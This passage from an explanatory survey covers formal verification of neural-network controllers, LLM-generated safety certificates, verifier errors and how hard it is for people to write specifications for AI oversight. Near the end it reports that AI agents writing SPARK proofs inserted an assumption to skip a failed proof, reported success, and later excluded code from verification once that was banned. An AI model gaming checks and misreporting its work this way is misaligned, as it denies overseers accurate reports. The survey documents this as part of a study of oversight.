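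The program then looks up the proof rule for the task and turns each of its conditions into a proof obligation. The example has four:

| Obligation | Why it holds | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| The control inputs stay between −1 and 1 | x/(1 + x²) always lies between −0.5 and 0.5 | cvc5 |
| W ≥ 0 on every initial state | W is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 there | Z3 |
| W < 0 on every unsafe state | the nearest one is 1.83 from the origin, where W is −2.34 | Z3 |
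| W rises wherever W = 0 | it rises at a rate of at least 0.3 | Lean |

Before any solver runs, the program tests the candidate on 5,000 sampled states. If it finds a violation, it returns the candidate to the model with up to five of the offending states. This candidate passed, but passing doesn't prove anything about the states that weren't sampled.

Next, a router chooses a checker for each obligation. Polynomial obligations go to SMT solvers. For most of the others, the language model decides whether to try an SMT solver first. If the solvers find a counterexample, the model receives it for its next proposal. If they give an inconclusive answer or reach the 30-second time limit, the obligation goes to Lean.

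The fourth obligation took this route because it contains cos x₁. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines. The solver dReal does, but it needs limits on every variable, and the specification covers the whole plane. That left cvc5, which ran out of time. A person might have noticed that W = 0 already keeps both variables between −1 and 1. Adding those limits would not have changed the question, and dReal could then have tried it.

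Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or other programs write out a proof and a small kernel checks every step. LLM2Cert fixes the statement of the theorem and asks the language model for the proof alone. In the example, the first proof referred to a fact about cosines by an incomplete name, and the second used a suggested replacement incorrectly. Lean accepted the third. Its argument starts from the rate at which W changes:

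dW/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

At points where W = 0, x₁² + x₂² equals 1. Each square is then at most 1, so the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the factor multiplying it lies between −1.4 and −1.2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term cannot be negative because a cosine is never below −1. The total is therefore at least 0.3.

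The model gets up to six rounds and 15 minutes for each Lean proof. If no attempt passes, the error messages go back to the proposing step, and the model may try another certificate. The limit is five certificates and 40 minutes per system.

Cao and colleagues found that a language model repaired more failed proofs when it received more detailed feedback. They tested three kinds of feedback on 26 obligations whose first Lean proof had failed. The model repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when given sorted messages that also listed matching facts from Lean's mathematical library.

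### Why a second checker helped more than extra guesses

The full method verified 81 of the 105 systems. Cao and colleagues compared it with three reduced versions:

| Proposals per system | Checkers | Systems verified |
|---|---|---|
| One, without feedback | SMT and Lean | 63 |
| Up to five | SMT only | 57 |
| Up to five | Lean only | 60 |
| Up to five | SMT and Lean | 81 |

Trying both checkers on a single proposal worked better than making repeated proposals with either checker alone. In many cases the certificate was already valid, and the hard part was proving it. The cosine in the running example comes from the system's equations, so the fourth obligation would usually still contain it with a new certificate, and cvc5 might time out again.

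A certificate also counts only if the checkers prove all its obligations. The 81 successful certificates had 296 obligations in total. SMT solvers proved 270 of these within 30 seconds, but the remaining 26 were spread over 23 certificates, so SMT solvers alone fully proved only 58 certificates. With 15 minutes per obligation, they fully proved one more certificate.

Lean is weaker on polynomial systems, where it proved 30 of the 41 certificates and SMT proved them all. Of the 40 certificates for other systems, Lean proved 34 and SMT 18. Lean is also slow on easy problems, because the language model has to write a proof for each. On average, a polynomial certificate took Lean 512 seconds and SMT less than two. With Lean alone, much of the 40 minutes is therefore spent on obligations that an SMT solver could settle immediately. For all but one of the 81 certificates, at least one checker could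 prove it alone, but no single checker could prove all 81.

The reconstructed figure of 63 counts the runs of the full method that succeeded without any feedback, so the 18 further successes show what feedback added. The comparison with 57 and 60 is less direct, because the model proposed new certificates in those runs.

Most of the 24 failures also happened at the proof stage. In six cases the program never received a readable candidate. The other 18 reached Lean, where at least 13 ended in some kind of timeout. In three, the program also confirmed that the candidate violated another obligation.

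### Older tools and neural controllers

Five older methods can handle 51 of the 105 systems between them. LLM2Cert verified 40 of these, and the older methods together verified 19, some under looser conditions. The older methods verified two systems that LLM2Cert could not. On the 49 systems that Fossil 2.0 supports, Fossil verified 8 and LLM2Cert verified 38.

Fossil had succeeded in nearly every run on its developers' own benchmarks, so these rankings depend heavily on who chooses the systems. LLM2Cert solved eight of the ten systems that Taheri and colleagues had left unsolved, but it used a newer model as well as a second checker.

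Only one of the 105 systems, a pendulum, comes with a neural controller. The controller is a single neuron, u = 20 tanh(−23.29θ − 5.27ω), where θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity. In 37 systems the language model must propose the controller, and the rest have no controller or a simple formula. One system is a ten-variable Hopfield network, but there the neural network is the system under control.

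The results therefore provide little evidence about controllers with hundreds of neurons. A language model could still write a short certificate for such a controller, but the inductiveness obligation would contain the entire network, and general SMT solvers handle such obligations badly. Using the method of Teuber and colleagues might avoid this. A language model could propose the control envelope and its invariant, neither of which includes the network, and a neural-network verifier could check that the network stays inside the envelope. Neither BarrierBench nor LLM2Cert tests this combination.

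### Training a small model on invented systems

Both of these projects use large general-purpose models. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, instead trained a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, for this single task. Too few solved examples exist for training, so they worked backwards. They picked a random polynomial B and constructed a system for which B is a valid certificate:

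f(x) = −∇B(x) + S(x)∇B(x)

The first part moves the state in the direction in which B falls fastest. The second part uses a skew-symmetric matrix S to turn the vector ∇B by a right angle, so it moves the state without changing B. For example, B = x² + y² − 1 has the gradient (2x, 2y). One choice of S turns this into (2y, −2x), and the system becomes ẋ = −2x + 2y and ẏ = −2y − 2x, a spiral towards the origin. Along the spiral, B changes at the rate −4x² − 4y², which is never positive. A program then places the initial set around the lowest point of B and the unsafe set around a high point at the edge of the region. Ren and Zhao produced 100,000 training examples from such systems and rescaled copies of them.

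The trained model writes a certificate in one attempt, and a sum-of-squares program checks it. Because the certificate is already fixed, the program no longer contains products of unknowns, and the problem becomes convex.

Ren and Zhao compared the model with Fossil 2.0 and with PENBMI, a solver that searches for the certificate and the multipliers at once, on 1,000 new systems:

| State variables | Language model | Fossil 2.0 | PENBMI |
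|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 95.2% | 54.8% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 73.9% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 41.7% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| All | 61.0% | 58.7% | 36.4% |
| Average time | 1.8 s | 14.3 s | 24.5 s |

Fossil's learned neural certificates succeeded more often on systems with two or three variables, and the language model did better on systems with four or five. But the test systems came from the same generator as the training examples, which favours the language model. The test systems are also all polynomial and have no controllers.

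*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024), an earlier paper, shows how large this advantage can be. The researchers also built each training system by starting from a known answer, here a Lyapunov function valid for the whole state space. Their models solved 99% of new systems from the same generator but 73% of systems from a different source. Adding 300 easier examples of another kind to the training set raised the second figure to 84%. On randomly generated polynomial systems, many of which may have no Lyapunov function, the models found one for 10.1%, compared with 2.1% for the best existing methods.

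Alfarano and colleagues also compared their trained models with 25 first-year master's students on 75 problems. The students solved about 9%, and the models solved 84%. The students were not experts, so the result is weak evidence of how an engineer with years of experience on similar systems would do. None of these projects tests an expert and a model working on the same invariant, since their loops run without a person between the specification and the result.

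### Asking for one clause at a time

An invariant for a large system often consists of many conditions, called clauses, that must all hold. A language model can get most of them right and still fail. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, observed this with a protocol in which several computers vote on whether to commit a transaction. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant and returned a counterexample after each failure, but the model ran out of time after 44 attempts.

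Each attempt had 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct. But the model often added a clause saying that an abort signal is sent only if some computer did not vote yes. This is false because a computer can vote yes and then crash, which also leads to an abort. The counterexample showed that the clauses failed together but not which one was wrong, so the model kept switching between similar versions.

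Their tool, IC3Syn, gives the model a smaller task within the existing IC3 algorithm. IC3 keeps a series of sets, each containing at least every state the system can reach within a certain number of steps. The tool looks for a state in the last set from which one step breaks the safety property, then traces backwards from that state. If the trace reaches an initial state, the protocol is unsafe. Otherwise, the model proposes clauses that exclude the state where the trace stopped, and the tool keeps only those that pass its checks. When two neighbouring sets become equal, no step leads out of that set, so it is an inductive invariant.

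For the voting protocol, this took two calls to the model and 171 seconds, and the final invariant needed eight extra clauses. IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test, work that often takes experts weeks or months. If the model suggests nothing useful, the program excludes the known bad states directly, so the search still ends when there are finitely many states. For a neural controller with a continuous state, this fallback could go on forever, as the attempt to trim the toy candidate |x| ≤ 2.5 did.

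### What the person still has to get right

A wrong guess from a language model, however fluent, wastes only solver time if a separate program checks every obligation against the original specification. This check matters more when the same model also writes the proofs, because it could make them easier by changing what has to be proved. LLM2Cert therefore locks the specification and the theorem, and rejects any Lean proof that contains a placeholder or relies on an extra axiom. It also prevents the model from shrinking the region to avoid a counterexample.

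The separation is weaker in BarrierBench, where the agent that runs the check may replace a sine or cosine with a polynomial approximation that the solver can handle. The approximation x − x³/6 is very close to sin x near zero, but at x = 2 it gives 0.67, while sin x is 0.91. A proof for the approximate system may not hold for the real one unless it also accounts for this error.

A person still has to write the specification, and published specifications can be wrong. Cao, Song and colleagues had to correct several while collecting their benchmark. One described three coupled machines that were supposed to settle at a single resting state. In the original coordinates, shifting all three angles by any equal amount gave another resting state, and a run that started at one of those would never reach the goal. They removed the redundant coordinate.

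Another system had a controller with a single tanh neuron. To hold the system still at the goal, the neuron had to output exactly 1 there, and it did not. No exact proof could therefore exist that the system settles at that goal, so the researchers dropped the controller and asked the language model to design a new one. A sound checker would have had to reject every certificate the model proposed for either of these original specifications.

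## Judging what a finished proof guarantees

A finished proof usually consists of a certificate, a list of proof obligations, and an "unsat" answer for each obligation. The person who has to rely on it, such as a customer or a regulator, did not choose the conditions, run the solver or build the model. An error in the conditions, the solver or the model can leave the machine unsafe even when every answer is "unsat".

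### Conditions that somebody relaxed

A Lyapunov function has to fall at every state except the goal, but near the goal it falls by almost nothing. In the toy system, V(x) = (4/3)x² falls by x² per step, which is only 0.0001 at x = 0.01. The solver dReal cannot confirm such a small fall because it works with a tolerance δ. When it searches for a state where V fails to fall, it may accept any state where V falls by δ or less. With δ = 0.001, every state within 0.03 of zero qualifies, and dReal may answer "δ-sat", which means only that a weakened version of the query has a solution. An "unsat" answer proves that the original query has no solution.

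Tool developers often avoid the problem by leaving out a small region around the goal. Cao and colleagues, whose program LLM2Cert proves the exact conditions, list examples from older tools. A Lyapunov example for Fossil 2.0 leaves out a ball of radius 0.01, and a method based on reinforcement learning leaves out one of radius 0.05.

The omission can hide a fault. Suppose the toy controller outputs 1 whenever |x| is below 0.01. From 0.005 the state jumps to 1.0075, shrinks for seven steps until it is below 0.01, and then jumps again. V falls at every state outside the excluded region, so the check succeeds, but the system never settles.

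A continuous-time system cannot jump like this. For such systems, Li and colleagues state that if V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂, and no path can leave the checked box, then every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. The run may do anything inside that small set, so the relaxed proof shows that the system gets near the goal but not that it converges to it. In discrete time, the engineer also has to check where a single step from the excluded region can lead.

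A tolerance in the inequality has a similar effect. In one discrete-time example, Li and colleagues check that V(x′) − 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶. This condition forces V down towards 10⁻⁵ but lets it stay anywhere below that.

BarrierBench permits polynomial approximations, and an engineer can account for their error by treating its largest possible value as a disturbance. For |x| ≤ 0.5, the polynomial x − x³/6 is within 0.0003 of sin x, and most proofs can still hold with an error that small.

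### What survived the exact conditions

Cao and colleagues measured how much such relaxations matter. They rechecked, without any relaxation, every certificate that the five older methods had found for the 51 systems they can handle between them:

| Method | Verified on its own terms | Confirmed under exact conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial certificates, checked with Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Fossil 2.0 | 8 of 49 | 5 |
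| Neural barrier functions, checked by linear bound propagation | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Formulas found by reinforcement learning | 1 of 7 | 0 |
| SynNLF (polynomial Lyapunov functions) | 7 of 8 | 3 |
| At least one method | 19 of 51 | 11 |

The solver returned δ-sat for four of the eight lost certificates, three from Fossil and one from reinforcement learning. The other four came from SynNLF, which checks a sum-of-squares condition in floating-point arithmetic and allows small numerical offsets. They failed when Cao and colleagues removed these offsets.

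A certificate lost in the recheck is unconfirmed but may still be valid. Among the 81 certificates that LLM2Cert verified, eight obligations first received a δ-sat answer, and the proof assistant Lean later proved all eight. The recheck of the older tools used the same kind of solver as each original method, so Lean might have confirmed some of the lost certificates too. Until someone confirms them, readers can rely on them only for the relaxed conditions.

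The exact conditions also have to imply the property. Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that they do for each type of task, so a reader does not have to trust a proof rule copied from a textbook.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers analyse a network as a function on real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after every operation. The result can depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. Graphics processors may change the order from one run to the next.

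Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating point error can invalidate a proof. They found inputs that violated the robustness claim for a network that a verifier had declared robust.

The function a verifier analyses can also differ greatly from the one the computer runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, modified a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the numerical precision or the order of additions. One modified network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of four tests. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the verifier would still have analysed a different function.

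Szász and colleagues built these networks to mislead verifiers, so their results do not show how often rounding matters in an ordinary controller. The results matter most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they do not trust. The researchers do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they suggest that such a verifier would need the deployed network to run its operations in a fixed order, and would have to reproduce that order, the precision and the rounding exactly.

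*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the more direct approach of verifying the network's C code with its exact floating-point behaviour. Half of the general-purpose software verifiers in its tests gave a significant number of wrong verdicts. Their developers have since removed most of these errors, but the tools cannot yet handle the scale of the problem.

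For a closed loop, a margin in the invariant can be enough to absorb rounding error. In the toy example, the loop takes every state in the candidate |x| ≤ 1.5 to within 1.25 of zero, so the candidate remains an invariant if rounding changes the next state by less than 0.25. The candidate |x| ≤ 2 has no margin, so the smallest rounding error in the wrong direction breaks it. The engineer still has to prove a bound on the rounding error for every order of operations the hardware may use.

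### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and contain bugs. In the regular track of the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 such cases, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and solved 3,164 problems. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers say they had an AI write the code.

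These counts do not distinguish a false proof from a failure to supply a counterexample. Formatting can also distort the scores. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that two tools lost points for incorrectly formatted output even though they had correctly identified both kinds of instance.

A count of zero is weak evidence too, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. They notice a false "unsat" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks address this. One consists of networks built from 100 logic formulas, half of which have a solution, so the right verdicts are known in advance. The other contains planted counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find.

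A reader can check a "sat" answer by running the network on the counterexample, but checking an "unsat" answer requires a proof. The check on a "sat" answer is less reliable near the border of a property, because the reference program that runs the network also rounds its results.

For the toy candidate |x| ≤ 1.5, such a proof can split the states into three cases, one for each linear piece of the controller. In the case x ≥ 1, the next state is x′ = 1.5x − 1. Multiplying x ≤ 1.5 by 1.5 and subtracting 1 gives x′ ≤ 1.25, which contradicts the query's condition x′ > 1.5. The proof file has to record only the split and the multipliers. A checker confirms that the cases cover every state and repeats the arithmetic, without any search.

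*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that checking a proof helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees. The verifier Marabou can produce proofs, but its built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, a weakness discussed in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Researchers have built a checker that is formally proved correct, but it does not support some basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks. *PICID* (2025) describes an extension of Marabou that writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an existing independent checker can read.

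Proofs also take up a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off some of its optimisations to produce them, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) makes proofs smaller but adds 7% to 20% to the running time. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) instead proves once that a verifier's rules for computing bounds are correct for every network.

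The competition does not yet require proofs of "unsat" answers, and Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal. Most results therefore still depend on trusting a solver. Even in LLM2Cert, Lean checked only 43 of the 296 obligations, and the other 253 depend on a solver's "unsat" answer.

If there is no proof file, a reader can ask for the result of a second verifier that shares no code with the first. They can also sample states, run the network on them and compare the outputs with the bounds the verifier computed. One competition entry, ACT, does this automatically to detect its own errors. Sampling can reveal a wrong bound but cannot show that all the bounds are right.

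### Disturbances and the time between steps

If the model contains no wind, the proof does not cover a windy day. The guarantee can also fail when a sensor reading is wrong, because the controller then responds to a state that the system is not in.

The toy system shows how the choice of invariant affects both. Suppose that each step adds a disturbance w, so x′ = 1.5x + u + w. Separately, suppose that there is no disturbance but the controller reads x + e instead of x. The largest errors that each invariant can tolerate are:

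| Invariant | Largest disturbance w | Largest sensor error e |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −2 to 2 | 0 | 1 |

At x = 2, the controller pushes with full force even if the sensor reads 1, so a sensor error of that size does no harm. But full force is only just enough to hold the state in place, so any outward disturbance moves it out of the set. The smallest of these sets is therefore better for an engineer who expects wind, and the largest for one who expects a poor sensor.

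Li and colleagues give a general condition for a set to remain invariant under disturbances in discrete time. Suppose V(x′) is at most (1 − κ)V(x) + ν, where ν is the most a disturbance can add to V in one step. The set V ≤ ρ then remains invariant if ν ≤ κρ, provided that no step leaves the checked box. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, a disturbance may add up to 0.1 per step. The verifier can prove the inequality, but the limit on the disturbance has to come from measurements or knowledge of the system.

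An engineer can extend a discrete-time proof to the time between steps by bounding how far the system moves in that time. If a craft flies at no more than 0.2 m/s and the proof computes its state once per second, the craft is never more than 0.1 m from a computed position. A proof that the computed positions avoid a forbidden region enlarged by 0.1 m therefore shows that the craft avoids the original region at all times. A continuous-time proof can instead overlook the controller's delay by assuming that it reacts instantly, as the first version of the car's braking rule did.

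### Cameras that misread the state

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) study systems that have to estimate their state. They assume the estimation error can take any value within fixed limits at every moment. For each point on a grid of states, they compute whether such errors could cause a failure before a time limit.

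In one of their examples, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator and tried increasingly wide error limits. With limits that covered 99.68% of the errors, they verified that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With limits that covered 99.7%, the opponent could force the same controller off the runway. Other settings of the steering formula remained safe, so the analysis also showed how to improve the controller.

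The 99.68% figure is the share of errors that fall within the limits, not the probability of safety, and about one error in 300 falls outside them. If the camera took one image per second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include at least one such error. That error might do no harm, but the guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee also assumes that real images produce errors like those in the simulator, and it covers only 20 seconds, whereas an inductive invariant would cover runs of any length. The computation uses a numerical grid, so the border between safe and unsafe states is approximate.

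Their second example is a rover that drives around obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction until the rover turns on its headlights, which resets the error to zero. For the rover's original controller, Lin and colleagues compared their method with 10,000 random simulations from each grid point. The simulations missed many unsafe states because random errors rarely combine in the worst way. For a neural network trained to imitate that controller, α,β-CROWN first bounded the steering commands that the errors could cause. The resulting unsafe region was larger, partly because these bounds were loose.

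### Watching the assumptions during operation

A monitor is a program that tests some of the model's assumptions while the system runs. After each step, it compares the measured state with the states the model allows. Suppose the toy system's real growth factor is 1.6 instead of 1.5. From x = 0.5, the model predicts 0.25 but the system moves to 0.3, so the monitor can raise an alarm while the state is still easy to control.

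An alarm can also come too late. From x = 1.7 the model predicts 1.55, but the system moves to 1.72. With a growth factor of 1.6, no permitted action can bring back a state above 5/3, so recovery is already impossible. A monitor therefore needs a backup controller and a proof that the backup can still recover when the alarm sounds. That proof must rely on a different model from the one that has just failed.

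Faulty sensors are harder to detect, because a monitor that reads the same camera as the controller receives the same wrong position. The monitor needs an independent measurement. Lin and colleagues' rover has a related safeguard, which turns on the headlights before the accumulated error can become dangerous. But the safeguard relies on an assumed rate of error growth and does not measure the error, so the lights may come on too late if the error grows faster than assumed.

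### An audit list

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the formula match the requirement? | A second encoding, written from the wording by somebody else. The error in the Aurora proof came to light this way. |
| Did the solver prove the exact conditions? | A list of every excluded region, tolerance and approximation, and an "unsat" or a Lean proof for each original condition. |
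| Which runs does the proof cover? | The initial states, the time limit if there is one, and a proof that no run leaves the checked region. |
| Is the verified network the one that runs? | Matching weight files, the precision and order of operations on the real hardware, and a rounding bound smaller than the invariant's margin. |
| Could the verifier be wrong? | A proof file that an independent checker has accepted or, failing that, agreement from an unrelated verifier. |
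| Does the model allow everything the system does? | Steps recorded on the real system, all of which satisfy Next, and measured limits on disturbances. |
| What happens between time steps? | A continuous-time proof that allows for the controller's delay, or a bound on movement between steps. |
| How wrong can the sensors be? | Errors measured under operating conditions, and the share of them that the proof's limits cover. |
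| What happens if an assumption fails? | A test in which the monitor detects the failure, and a proof that the backup controller can recover from there. |

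## Whether people can specify enough to oversee AI

A person could write the docking spacecraft's speed limit in one line. Overseeing more general AI with proofs would require someone to write specifications for far messier systems, and several researchers expect this to become the main obstacle. They argue that machines increasingly propose and prove things on their own, but a proof establishes only what its specification states. How much people can oversee with proofs therefore depends on how well they can write and check specifications.

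The claim about machines has strong support. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude, the company's language model, wrote the proof's 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Nobody has to read them, because Lean's kernel checks every step. For the same reason, Kleppmann (2025) expects in *Prediction* that verification will become much cheaper and far more common.

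Fermat's theorem is easy to specify, though, because its statement fits on one line that any mathematician can compare with a textbook. Most programs have no such statement. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that has to sort a list. If the specification only requires the output to be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The program is useless even though the proof that it meets the specification is correct. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

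The argument also assumes that people find specifications hard to write and check, and that machines cannot take over this work. Lahiri (2026) gives a reason for the second assumption in *Intent Formalization*: "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". A machine can write a specification, but only the person who wanted the program can confirm that it is right.

### How well people read and write formal properties

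Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) tested a common claim in robotics, that people can understand what a robot will do by reading its formal specification. They found 25 papers that made claims like this, none of which had tested them on anyone but the papers' own authors. They then asked 62 adults, some of them formal-methods researchers, to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who stand still.

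Each participant judged 30 cases. A case showed the starting positions and a specification in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic with time limits and numerical conditions. The specification restricted which plans the blue team could follow. Participants had to say whether every permitted plan wins, some permitted plan loses, or no plan satisfies the specification.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants also tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications but wrong more than half the time about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In a safety check, this error is worse than rejecting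 a valid specification, because it lets a bad one through.

Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred it. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (a correlation of 0.28), but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Siu and colleagues do not apply their figure directly to real systems. The participants were new to the task, and a wrong answer cost them only a small bonus. Winning had an exact definition in this game, so a solver could in principle have answered every question. The experiment shows that people are poor at working out what a specification implies, which machines do well, but it did not test whether people can say what should count as winning.

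Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied writing as well as reading. They used linear temporal logic, the kind with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A first round with 90 students produced a pool of questions, and three further groups answered a selection of them:

| Group | People | Wrong answers when reading formulas | Wrong answers when writing them |
|---|---|---|---|
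| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who had met the logic before | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

People's most common mistake when writing formulas was leaving out "always". A formula without a temporal operator describes only the first state of a run. If an engineer wrote |x| ≤ 3 for the toy system but meant "always |x| ≤ 3", the formula would hold for every run that starts within 0.5 of zero. It would hold even with the controller switched off, although a run starting at 0.5 would then pass 3 at the fifth step.

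Many also misread "until". The formula "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, so "keep your distance until you receive clearance" also requires clearance to come. Half the students in the 2021 group missed this when reading formulas, as did nine of the 11 who thought aloud.

These rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes in practice. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused confusion, and most participants were students on one course who had no tool to test what their formulas meant. Even so, researchers who knew the logic got more than a quarter of short formulas wrong, and a full specification can combine dozens of such formulas.

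### What a correct specification is worth to a coding agent

The largest experiments on machine-written specifications come from software. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects, each of which already had an official fix and hidden tests. To each they added a formal specification of what the fix must achieve and a version of the fix that a program could prove correct. In one example, the plotting library matplotlib cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires each edge of the plot's bounding box to touch the outermost data point on that side and no point to lie outside.

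They then gave the issues to the language model Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help. The ranges cover three verification systems:

| What the agent received | Issues resolved, according to the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| A verifier, to use with a specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

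A correct specification also shows which functions need changing, and this accounts for about three points of the gain. The other seven come from the rest of its content. The specifications the agent wrote for itself made no real difference.

However, the hidden tests miss many patches that behave differently from the official fix. The unaided agent's success rate was 85.0% on the tests, but it fell to 58.2% when an auditor searched for inputs that exposed such differences. With a structured English specification, the rate was 97.8% on the tests and 80.0% after the same kind of audit. With the formal specifications, almost every patch that passed the tests also had a successful proof.

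Ma and colleagues also asked the agent to write specifications without a patch, and 46% to 61% of these passed an audit. The agent seldom described a function wrongly, but in 42.5% of cases its specification left out part of the behaviour that the issue required, so a program could satisfy the specification and still contain the bug. Another result fits this explanation. When the agent knew which functions to change, wrote its own specification and had to prove its code against it, it succeeded on 89.6% to 92.0% of issues, compared with 88.2% when it had the same information but no verifier, even though the test with the verifier was stricter. A self-written specification may therefore help once somebody has said what it must cover.

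The experiment measures the value of a correct specification, not whether anyone can write one from a bug report. An agent that had seen the official fix and the hidden tests wrote the correct specifications. Other language models audited them, and people inspected only some by hand.

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the bottleneck may not last. Wang and colleagues trained language models to write Lean specifications for programming exercises. Specifications are hard to use as training data because a statement such as "no shorter path exists" cannot be run on an example. They therefore had the model write each condition on the output in two forms, one that states what a correct answer is and one that a computer can run. They based the training reward on tests against known right and wrong answers. Training raised the share of problems for which a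 medium-sized model produced an acceptable specification within four attempts from 14.3% to 84.3%, higher than for any of the leading commercial models they tested.

These exercises are self-contained, and each comes with a reference solution that supplies the right answers, so the method relies on someone having already decided what the program should do. Experts still found errors in 21 of 300 problems that had passed both the tests and a review by language models. In nine cases, both forms of the condition contained the same misunderstanding, so proving that the two forms agree could not have revealed it.

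### Who chose the properties in the large proofs of 2026

The largest verification project of the year needed people to write very few specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took experts 20 person-years.

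The proofs build on existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs small programs that feed random input to a library to find crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these programs. Each proof shows that, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the compiled program ends normally on every input below 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

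Whoever wrote the test program decided which functions it calls, but the rest of the property, that the program does not crash, is the same for every library. People can specify that without knowing what a library is for, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could also be proved not to crash. The guarantee is still valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors.

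*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project that dealt more fully with what the software should do. AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada programming language designed for proofs. The software includes encryption routines and programs for secure connections, and the verifier proved 49,280 obligations. A human supervisor gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote none of the code or proofs for these parts. The work on one encryption scheme took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for comparable work. Philipp bases the estimate of a 20- to 40-fold saving on that single comparison.

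For most of this software, the proofs exclude only run-time errors such as overflows. For a few simpler routines, the agents proved that the code computes the intended function, using specifications they wrote themselves. A person wrote the specification for one part, a table for looking up stored values.

The program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, passed every obligation despite containing a mistake. The standard derives each encryption key from four pieces of data in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. None of the obligations concerned the order. The opening exchange with another computer also worked, since it does not use these keys. The fault appeared when OpenSSH, a widely used program written by someone else, could not read the first encrypted packet. Testing against an independently written program exposed this error much as the second encoding exposed the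 one in the Aurora proof.

The agents also tried to avoid proof obligations. When one could not complete a proof, it inserted a command that makes the verifier assume the missing fact, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from verification instead. Banning all exclusions would not work, because code that uses the network has a legitimate need for them, so a person has to check each one.

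| Project | What the proofs establish | Who decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 123 libraries | no crash or memory error | authors of existing tests, plus a general rule |
| SPARK security protocols | no run-time errors | a general rule built into the verifier |
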